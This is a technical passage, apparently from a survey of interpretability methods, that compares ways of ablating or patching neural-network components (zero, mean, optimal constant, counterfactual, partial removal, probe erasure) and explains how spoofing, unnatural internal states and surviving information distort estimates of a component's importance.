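Even a total ablation can do two kinds of damage. It can remove information that A(x) carried about the input (*deletion*), and the replacement value can insert misleading information (*spoofing*).

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, with opposite labels, and depends entirely on A to tell them apart. If the model loses A's information and responds sensibly, it gives each label a probability of one half. The loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, measured as the KL divergence from the intact output (a distance between probability distributions that is zero when they are identical). Inserting A(x′) while the model processes x instead makes it give the wrong label a probability of 1, so the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the information that the input is x, so the difference in loss comes entirely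 from the false evidence for x′ in the second.

Spoofing can also happen when the replacement doesn't point to any particular wrong input. The replacement may contradict what other components carry about x, and later layers may then compute something incoherent from a combination of values that never occurred in training. This damage adds to the drop used to measure A's importance, even though it has nothing to do with the information A supplied.

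### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest gap

The measure of damage in Li and Janson's work is the *ablation loss gap*, the average loss of the ablated model against the intact model's own output:

Δ = E[L(M(X; A = a), M(X))]

The intact model has zero loss against itself, so if the output utility is minus this loss, Δ is the necessity score. It can never be negative, because any change in the output counts as damage, even an improvement.

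The optimal constant is the value a\* that minimises Δ. The proof that no total ablation can have a smaller gap takes only a few lines. Let

g(a) = E[L(M(X; A = a), M(X))]

be the average loss for a fixed replacement a. Any total ablation replaces A with some value R, which may be random but is independent of X. Among the runs where R happens to equal r, the inputs have their ordinary distribution, so the average loss in those runs is g(r). The gap of the whole method is therefore E[g(R)], an average of values of g. Since a\* minimises g, g(a\*) ≤ g(r) for every r, and an average of numbers that are all at least g(a\*) is also at least g(a\*).

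The proof requires R to be independent of the input x. With a counterfactual input, R depends on x, so the runs where R = r involve only certain inputs, and their average loss need not be g(r). A partial ablation can have a smaller gap than the optimal constant because it removes less.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss a total ablation adds beyond the optimal gap is due to spoofing, because the optimal constant also carries no information about x, but the model performs better with it.

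### A worked example

Suppose a component's value is 5 + s, where s is +1 or −1 equally often, and the model outputs that value minus 5, so the intact model outputs s. Loss is the squared difference between the model's output after the component is replaced and the intact output.

If one replaces the component with a constant c, the output is c − 5 and the expected loss is

E[(c − 5 − s)²] = (c − 5)² + 1

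because s averages to zero and s² is always 1. Zero ablation has c = 0 and a loss of 26. The mean is c = 5, with a loss of 1, and the formula shows that no constant does better. Resampling inserts 5 + s′ with an unrelated s′. Half the time s′ equals s and the loss is 0, and half the time it has the wrong sign and the loss is 4, so the average is 2.

| Removal mode | Output after removal | Expected loss |
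|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | 26 |
| Resample | s′, unrelated to s | 2 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual that always flips s | −s | 4 |
| Added noise with variance 0.25 | s + noise | 0.25 |

The loss of 1 comes from removing the information about s. Resampling doubles this loss because it supplies the wrong value of s half the time, and the flipping counterfactual supplies the wrong value every time. Adding noise gives a loss well below the supposed minimum only because s can still mostly be recovered from the noisy value.

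Zero ablation has by far the largest loss, at 26. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on each input. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. Here the average is 5 and the deviation is s, so the zero-ablation loss splits exactly into 25 from removing the average and 1 from removing the deviation.

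The mean is optimal in this example because the output is linear in the component and the loss is squared distance. Li and Janson identify this case as the theoretical justification for mean ablation. Without linearity, the mean can be a poor choice. Suppose the component is +1 or −1 equally often and the output is its square, so the intact output is always 1. Mean ablation inserts 0, a value the component never takes, which changes the output to 0 and gives a loss of 1. Replacing the component with a constant 1 or a resampled value gives a loss of 0. Someone relying on mean ablation would wrongly conclude that the output depends on the input.

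Li and Janson propose a finer test, which fits several constants instead of one and uses the best of them for each input. If k constants are enough to bring the loss close to zero, the component in effect sorts inputs into k classes. For 5 + s, the constants 4 and 6 bring the loss to zero, so the component only makes a binary distinction.

### How much the choice matters on IOI

Li and Janson ablated all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on IOI prompts. They found the optimal constants by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

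| Removal mode | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about eight-ninths of the performance drop under zero ablation does not come from losing information about the input. Under mean ablation, which many papers treat as the careful choice, the share is still two-thirds.

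In the counterfactual row, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap for the median component but only about 12% on average. A few components with very large counterfactual gaps must account for the difference. These could be the components that carry the names, since a value from another prompt would insert a specific wrong name, while the best constant would favour no particular name.

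Li and Janson use the correlation with counterfactual ablation as evidence that the optimal constant measures the right thing, arguing that well-matched counterfactuals were previously the best way to avoid spoofing. This evidence is useful, but counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth, because it is partial and, as Li and Janson argue elsewhere in the paper, also suffers from spoofing. The correlation of 0.907 shows that two methods with different weaknesses rank components in much the same order, and that the ranking from zero ablation is the outlier.

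The removal mode can also affect how well a ranking identifies components of a known type. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone, then measured how well the ranking identified the known backup heads on IOI. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with Gaussian replacement and 0.753 with the mean. None of these scores is good, because removing one head at a time is a poor way to find backups, but changing only the replacement value moved the score by up to 0.15.

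The choice of replacement sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that its search had linked most strongly to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data. Evidently the average output of these heads contributes little, and performance falls because the model loses the part of their output that varies with the problem.

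### Components that supply a useful constant

On Li and Janson's account, the 25 points that zero ablation adds in the worked example are spoofing, because the later computation receives a value that it never received in training. An engineer who deleted the component would instead attribute them to the loss of the 5, which the model needs and the component supplied. This explanation involves no false information about the input.

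Large language models contain an example of this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations in these models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a hidden state of about 40,000 activations has at most four of these. The largest is around 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values barely change from one text to another.

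Sun and colleagues set these numbers to a fixed value in the layer where they first appear and let the model continue:

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | Average accuracy on five question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of average-sized activations to zero had no effect. The massive activations are therefore among the most necessary components in the model according to the zero-ablation score, but don't matter at all according to the mean-ablation score. Replacing them with the optimal constant must give the same result as replacing them with the mean, because the gap for the optimal constant cannot exceed the gap for the mean under the same loss.

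Both scores are partly right, because the massive activations carry almost no information about the input, but the model does not work without them. They therefore cannot explain why the model answers one question differently from another, but calling them "unimportant" on the basis of a mean ablation would badly mislead anyone planning to delete them. Li and Janson's own zero ablations do not fully test this kind of dependence, because they leave the first token position untouched on the grounds that it is identical for every prompt.

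The choice of replacement affects how much of a model can be pruned. García-Carrasco and colleagues went through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first, ablated each component on a task such as completing a three-letter acronym, and permanently removed it if the output changed by less than a threshold. With zero ablation, they could cut the model's size by at most about 20% before accuracy on acronyms collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed all but two attention heads, making the model 33% smaller (not counting the embedding matrices), and it still got every validation example right. The other 142 of the 144 heads survive in that model as fixed vectors, so the task needs only two heads to respond to the input, but this doesn't mean it could be done without the others.

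Whether a component is constant also depends on the set of inputs. If every prompt in the test set is in French, a component that detects French has the same value on all of them, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing. Mean and optimal ablation would both give it a score of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. The same component might get a high score on a test set with several languages.

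### Limits of the optimal constant

The optimal gap is the smallest among total ablations, but it can still include spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component normally carries strong, exact information, there may be no value that represents ignorance. Suppose a component is +1 or −1 equally often and the output is its sign, with zero counted as positive. Replacing the component with any constant fixes the output at +1 or −1, which is wrong half the time and gives an expected squared error of 2. A model that could output 0 when the information is missing would have an expected squared error of 1. Half of the optimal gap is therefore still spoofing, which can't be detected from the measurement alone.

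A fitted constant could also push the model into using a mechanism that plays no part in the intact computation, and the gap would then understate how much the intact model relied on A. Li and Janson mention this risk but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The IOI circuit gives some reason to doubt this, since GPT-2 small has heads that take over the copying when the usual ones are removed.

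The risk grows when a researcher removes many components at once and fits constants for all of them. Li and Janson searched for small IOI circuits by ablating every connection outside the circuit. At 1,000 connections, the best circuits under optimal constants had 32% lower loss than those under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than those under mean ablation, and 88% lower than those under resampling. Either less spoofing or a large set of constants that together adjust the remaining model to the task would produce this pattern, and the comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

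Zero ablation needs no preparation and mean ablation needs one pass over the reference data, but optimal ablation needs a small training run for each constant, repeated for every new task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods under counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation, reports that the running time of optimal ablation becomes intractable as models grow.

### Parts that must tolerate any partial removal

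An optimal constant certifies a component as dispensable if the model does well with one particular replacement. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, set a much stricter standard. Their method splits each weight matrix of a network into a sum of simple pieces and assigns every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. It then multiplies the piece by a mask

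m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with g = 0.3 can shrink to any level down to 30%, and one with g = 0 can shrink to nothing. The importance values are right if the output stays about the same for every combination of the r's. An unimportant piece must therefore tolerate full removal, removal by half, and removal together with any selection of other unimportant pieces.

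Halving a component can reveal a dependence that removing it entirely misses. Suppose the output is a(2 − a) and a = 2. The output is 0, and setting a to zero leaves it at 0, so zero ablation would suggest that a is dispensable. But halving a to 1 changes the output to 1.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to a small language model, requires that any combination of unimportant pieces be removable, because the effects of pieces can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a single joint ablation would make both look unimportant. Removing either alone shifts the output by 3, so under this requirement both count as important.

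This standard agrees with zero ablation about components that supply a useful constant. Suppose a component always equals 5 and the output is the component minus 5. The component's optimal gap is zero, but shrinking it by half moves the output from 0 to −2.5. In Li and Janson's terms, shrinking a component is also a partial ablation, because what remains still depends on the input. This standard differs from optimal ablation in how many such ablations must leave the output unchanged.

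Nobody can run every combination, so in practice the standard is only as strict as the search for violations. The 2025 method draws the masks at random. The 2026 version also uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combination. Its test model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and an average token uses 205 of about 10,000 active pieces. Random masks raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. The KL divergence from the intact output was 0.83 with 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 with 80 steps, and 25.3 with 160.

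Taken literally, the standard is not met here, since some combination of supposedly unimportant pieces wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as clearly not robust at 160 steps or more, but add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. A search over thousands of masks can line up many tiny effects in one direction, and the model may never produce anything like the resulting state on a real input. The standard leaves open how much adversarial damage should count against a decomposition. The results do show that surviving random removals is much weaker evidence than surviving a deliberate search.

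### Removal followed by retraining

Training the model to cope with a missing component can also prevent spoofing. Dropout sets random parts of a network to zero at each training step, so later layers learn to treat a zero as "no information". Li and Janson accept that zero ablation then measures deletion accurately. But dropout also tends to make the network spread each computation over many components, so the score describes a network in which each component matters less than it would have without dropout.

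One can also remove the component first and retrain the rest. The resulting score is

N_retrain(A) = U(intact) − max over weights θ of U(model with weights θ and no A)

The necessity score measures what this model loses without A when all the other weights stay fixed, while the retrained score measures what the best model without A would lose. Suppose that in the 5 + s example the value of s is also available in another component, which the model ignores. Retraining can connect that component to the output and bring the loss to zero, whereas replacing A with the optimal constant still gives a loss of 1. The retrained score would therefore not reflect the intact model's dependence on A for s.

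The retrained score is useful when a developer wants to know whether a smaller architecture could do the job, or whether deleting a component would permanently remove a capability, because both depend on how the model responds to further training. The score is hard to measure accurately because a training run may fail to find the best weights, which makes the missing component look more important than it is. Deleting part of a text and letting a model continue from what remains raises related questions about what fills the gap, but involves no retraining.

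The table sets out what each mode removes and inserts, and which confounds it leaves.

| Removal mode | What it removes | What it inserts | Confound that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output, including its average | Zero | Mixes the loss of information with the loss of a useful constant; later layers may never have received a zero |
| Mean | Variation across inputs | The average over a reference set | Useful constants look dispensable; the average may be a value the component never takes |
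| Resample | The link to the current input | The value from an unrelated input | Specific but wrong information |
| Counterfactual input | Whatever differs between the paired prompts | The value from the matched prompt | Shared information survives; the new value may support a wrong answer |
| Added noise | An unknown share of the information | A random disturbance | Information survives under the noise; the values may be unusual |
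| Optimal constant | Variation across inputs | The least damaging fixed value | Some spoofing; useful constants look dispensable; the fit may bring unused mechanisms into play |
| Any partial removal | Any share of any set of unimportant pieces | The same pieces at reduced strength | Untested combinations; damage from states that never occur in use |
| Removal with retraining | The component and the model's original way of using it | Newly trained weights | The score describes a different model |

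## Unnatural internal states and information that survives removal

Even an ordinary replacement value can cause spoofing, because the rest of the network keeps the values that went with the original, and the combination may never occur on real inputs. An intervention can also remove too little. If a layer holds the same information in two places and a researcher deletes only one, the size of the drop in performance does not show whether the model needs the information. Deleting more of the layer leaves less of the information behind but tends to push the model further from its normal states.

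### Ordinary values in unnatural combinations

Suppose a layer holds four numbers, and the model's decision depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½(h₃ + h₄)

where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every real input. They always cancel, so h₃ and h₄ settle the decision. One input gives the state (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The decision flips, just as it would if h₂ carried the relevant information. A 3 is a normal value for h₂, but it never occurs next to h₁ = 1. Zero ablation runs into the same trouble, since setting h₂ to 0 moves y from 1 to 2.

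The example comes from *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), where *divergence* means an intervened state's departure from the natural ones. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but divergence doesn't require it. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, lie on its edge. Taking one coordinate from each gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. If high values of one neuron rule out high values of another, the natural states don't fill such a box.

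They also measured divergence for three common interventions in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between two groups' average activations.
- A *sparse autoencoder* replaces an activation vector with a reconstruction built from a small number of learned features.
- *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, uses gradient descent to find a direction or subspace whose value, when swapped between prompts, changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

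The main measure was the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into another. For all three methods, the distance between natural and intervened vectors exceeded the distance between two sets of natural vectors. This establishes that divergence is common, but distance alone doesn't show whether the divergence affects any conclusion.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

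Divergence from natural internal states is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. Suppose the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W. If the intervention adds a vector v from the *null space* of W, meaning that Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. Similarly, if later layers respond only to the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect on the output, even though it may produce a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

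Divergence is *pernicious* when it brings in a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive in natural states but affects the output once the intervention activates it. Grant and colleagues construct a layer with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. They then add the mean difference between the classes to states from class B:

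| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, input 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, input 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, input 1, after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, input 2, after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches turn B into A, so the intervention has a 100% success rate. However, the entire score on input 1 comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates, while on input 2 it comes from unit 1, which class A uses.

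As a check, Grant and colleagues project the patched state back onto the region between the natural class A states. The score falls to 0, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the flip. But the projection also removes the effect on input 2, where the patch had used a normal unit. In both cases the projected state is the midpoint between the two natural states, which scores 0 even though both of those states belong to class A. The check replaces one unnatural state with another, much as a mean ablation can insert a value that the component never takes.

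A patched state can also behave normally in one context and abnormally in another. In an extended version of the network, the patched state gives A as long as a separate context signal is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it gives a third class, C, which no natural state would produce at that signal strength. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*. Nobody can test every context, so they recommend reporting the divergence and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

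Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If the claim is only that adding the vector makes the model answer A, it doesn't matter that unit 3 produced the effect. It matters a great deal if the claim is that the model normally recognises class A this way. Similarly, a drop in a necessity test that is produced through a hidden pathway still shows functional influence under the stated removal mode, but the score may not measure anything the intact model relied on.

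### The dormant-pathway illusion

A search for a meaningful direction can end up combining a part that varies but has no effect with a part that has an effect but never varies. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this in a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

Unit h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Unit h₃ copies the input to the output. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. Taking the value along v from a run with x = 5 and inserting it into a run with x = 1 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if v carried the input, although the variation came from h₁ and the effect on the output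 came from h₂.

Ablation can produce the same illusion. Projecting out v, which sets the state's value along v to zero, changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output from 1 to 0. This drop makes the model appear to depend entirely on v, but setting both h₁ and h₂ to zero, which removes v and everything else in the h₁–h₂ plane, leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The model needs information about which of the two names came first, and they used DAS to look for a direction carrying this information in the layer 8 MLP, which is not part of the known IOI circuit. They then split the direction into the part that the MLP's output matrix passes on and the part in its null space. The matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the neuron space has no effect on the output. The table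 gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% would mean that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Part of the layer 8 MLP patched | Logit difference removed |
|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% |
| Only the part that reaches the output | 13.5% |
| Only the part in the null space | 0% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |

Most of the direction's effect depends on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. Swapping the entire activation slightly strengthens the original answer. In the residual stream just after layer 8, by contrast, patching along a direction found by DAS removed 140.7% of the logit difference, and patching the full stream removed 123.6%.

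Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue mainly that the genuine direction in the toy network also fails the null-space test. The part of h₃ that reaches the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shortened vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. They conclude that natural variation generally extends into null spaces, and that a test which penalises this will reject correct explanations.

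The 80% figure depends on whether the patch rescales the vector. Patching the subspace spanned by (0, 0.4, 0.2) requires rescaling that vector to length 1, which gives an output of 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network it removes it. However, the illusory direction v then passes the test too, because only one direction in this network, (0, 2, 1), affects the output, and every candidate becomes the same vector after the split and rescaling. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine h₃ only 20%. The toy network therefore shows that the illusion can exist, but it is unsuitable for evaluating the test for it. The GPT-2 case doesn't have this problem, because 768 dimensions reach the output.

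Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The direction in the MLP changed the model's choice of name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the logit difference by about half without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually share a signal, so three contributions of this size would be enough to flip the choice. The objection is stronger for a second experiment, on factual recall, because DAS trained on a single pair of facts and could find a direction that just produces the one answer it was trained on.

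The disagreement is partly about what counts as a representation. The layer 8 MLP can be described as containing two directions that both carry name order and always cancel, and Wu and colleagues would consider this a fact about the network worth discovering. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically possible but find it implausible that almost every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair. On either view, the 46.7% effect of patching the direction isn't the layer's contribution to the answer, because patching the whole layer has no such effect. Removing or patching the full component is therefore a useful check on any effect found for a direction inside it.

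### Detectors tested on planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeed by the wrong mechanism, so there is nothing to check a detector against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get round this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u · x − b)

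where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The threshold b is slightly above the highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and the model's decisions on them stay the same, but an intervention that pushes x far enough along u activates it.

The benchmark has two tasks, subject–verb agreement and the choice of "he" or "she". Liu and Chen give the pathways four forms. In three of them the activity is visible in single neurons: new units that are normally silent, a strong push to one existing neuron, or a push spread over 64 neurons. The fourth spreads the push over 128 neurons and keeps each neuron within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual. They get the true label for an intervention that produced the intended answer by rerunning it with the pathway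 switched off. If the answer flips back, the intervention succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

The simplest detectors measure how far the altered activation is from natural activations at the point of intervention. Nearest-neighbour distance uses the closest natural example, while Mahalanobis distance accounts for natural activations varying more in some directions than in others. Liu and Chen also test a method by Grant and colleagues that extracts the unnatural part of the activation, adds it to natural runs, and measures how much the output changes.

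The paper's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, tests activity further downstream. It records each later MLP neuron's range over natural runs with the same output. It then reruns the intervention with each of these neurons kept within its range and measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. A variant first projects each layer's activity onto a flat surface fitted to its nearest natural examples.

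Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover different models, tasks and forms of pathway.

| Detector | Pathway visible in single neurons | Every neuron within its range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
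| Grant and colleagues' method | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, with projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

An activation's distance from natural states, measured at the intervention site, is often worse than guessing at detecting interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, these successes were closer to natural states than genuine ones in every model. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can let a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while the normal mechanism needs a larger one. This is a problem for existing tools such as the software library described in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which flags patched activations with a large Mahalanobis distance, then labels them pernicious if the effect on the output is large and harmless if it is small. An intervention on the model's real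 mechanism should also have a large effect, so the rule cannot distinguish it from a pernicious one.

The high scores for Hidden-Pathway Contribution deserve less weight because, when the planted units are normally silent, forcing neurons into their natural range switches those units off, which is almost the operation that defines the true label. For this reason, Liu and Chen treat the three visible forms as a sanity check. The in-range form is the harder test, and no detector works reliably on it across models.

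The benchmark also shows that optimised searches tend to find hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, the planted units supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of its successes. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, it still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, mostly through the planted units. In GPT-2, a training penalty on unnatural downstream activity reduced the share of successes that relied on the pathway from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty worked only when DAS had access to the real signal.

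Grant and colleagues try a similar remedy at the site itself, training DAS to keep altered states close to natural states with the same intended values. In a synthetic task, this lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and the site-distance scores in the table support this caution.

In models without planted units, Liu and Chen found unnatural single-neuron activity behind at most 0.8% of successes for standard patching and DAS, with one exception. When DAS was barred from its usual directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement appeared to depend on such activity. These are only candidates, since forcing neurons into their range can itself cause later components to compensate. The low figure elsewhere doesn't rule out wrong mechanisms either. On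 planted pathways, the same measure detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons revealed them but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. The study also didn't test zero or mean ablations, so the 0.8% figure is little evidence about those.

### A removed direction and a surviving variable

The opposite failure is common in work with probes. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some variable from a layer's activations. Its weights give a direction w of length 1, and a standard follow-up is to project this direction out while the model runs:

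h′ = h − (h · w)w

When people ablate a variable, they take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model uses it, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Both readings assume that the ablation removed the variable. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this assumption by training a new probe on the altered activations.

The main experiments use small four-layer models of several types, including transformers and Mamba, which processes a sequence by updating a running state. The three tasks are to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (Parity), a sequence of permutations of three items, and how deeply brackets are nested (Dyck). In the Mamba model on Parity, the original probe had an accuracy of 0.987, and a new probe trained after the removal had 0.988. The new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained models. On Dyck, the removal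 reduced the models' task accuracy by close to a third, but nesting depth stayed as readable as before.

Jiang explains this with a layer that stores a binary variable y twice, as h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting it out gives h′ = (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. Accuracy collapses if the model's later layers use the first coordinate and doesn't change if they use the second. The layer still contains y in both cases, so whether accuracy drops shows which copy the later layers use, not whether they need y.

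The example assumes that the probe uses only one copy of y. If the two copies were equally clean, a probe trained in the usual way would weight them equally, and projecting out the probe's direction would remove y entirely. But real copies are rarely equally clean, so a probe gives more weight to the cleaner one, and much of the noisier one remains after the projection.

Removing a probe's direction can also leave accuracy almost unchanged because the model's activations hardly vary along that direction. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on Parity, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.02%. The same model lost most of its performance when Jiang deleted a larger subspace.

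### Erasing every linear trace

To delete the surviving copies as well, Jiang uses *iterative nullspace projection*, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020:

1. Train a linear probe for the variable at one layer.
2. Project the probe's direction out of all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and project out its direction too.
4. Continue until no linear probe does better than chance, or until the number of directions reaches a fixed limit.

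For h = (y, y), a probe in the second round would find the remaining copy, and nothing would be left after two rounds. Deleting all the collected directions in the running model and measuring its behaviour is called *amnesic probing*, after work by Elazar and colleagues in 2021. Jiang also deletes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, since losing many dimensions can do damage whatever they hold. The relative loss is

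(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On Parity, where chance is 50%, a relative loss of 0.71 would take a model from 99% to about 64%.

The larger deletion reversed the earlier conclusion. On Parity and the permutation task, removing a single direction had cost the small models between 0 and 4.9%. Removing the full set cost between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and model type, against at most 0.039 for random subspaces. The contrast may be less sharp than this, because the paper's appendix also lists single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity models. Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models and deleted up to 256 of their 768 dimensions:

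| Model and task | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random subspace | Accuracy of a new probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 0.71 | 0.024 | 0.54 |
| Mamba-130M, Parity | 0.89 | 0.013 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 0.92 | 0.418 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck | 0.71 | 0.103 | 0.49 |

On Parity, the gap between the probe directions and the random subspaces is strong evidence that the model depends on something in the deleted directions. The exact sizes are uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19 over four training runs. Erasure was also incomplete, since only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance within the limit, so Jiang regards the losses as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. They may exceed the effect of losing the variable alone, because the deleted directions may hold other things the model needs.

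In the small models, nearly all the Parity and permutation results come from the last layer, which is followed only by the output stage, and the probed variable is also the answer the model has to give. If no linear probe can read the answer there, a linear output head can hardly do so either, so a large loss is close to guaranteed. Such a loss confirms that the deletion worked but is little evidence about how the model computes the answer. One Mamba model is a puzzling exception: erasing 23 directions left a new probe at 0.514 but caused no loss. Perhaps the answer survived in a nonlinear form that the final normalisation made readable again.

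Iterative nullspace projection removes the information that linear probes can read, but a network's later layers are nonlinear and may be able to read what remains. At the layers Jiang checked, a small nonlinear probe was at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than a linear one before any deletion, but this doesn't rule out a nonlinear trace remaining afterward. Jiang cites later work by Ravfogel and colleagues in which erasing a concept so that one type of nonlinear probe couldn't read it didn't stop another type from reading it. So if a model keeps working after linear erasure, it may still be using the variable.

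### When the deletion is too large

Deleting a large subspace reintroduces the problem of unnatural states. In the small Dyck models, the procedure reached its limit of 100 out of 128 directions, and deleting 100 random directions lowered relative accuracy by 0.31 to 0.64. In Pythia-160M, deleting a random third of the dimensions lowered it by 0.418.

The random subspace gives only a rough estimate of this collateral damage. It has the same number of dimensions as the deleted subspace, but activations may vary much less along it. Jiang matched variance only for single random directions, and removing those caused a loss of at most 0.004. Projection also sets the deleted coordinates to zero rather than to their averages, which can remove a useful constant along with the variable. Because the effects of removals don't simply add up, subtracting 0.418 from 0.92 does not give the share of Pythia's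 loss that is due to nesting depth.

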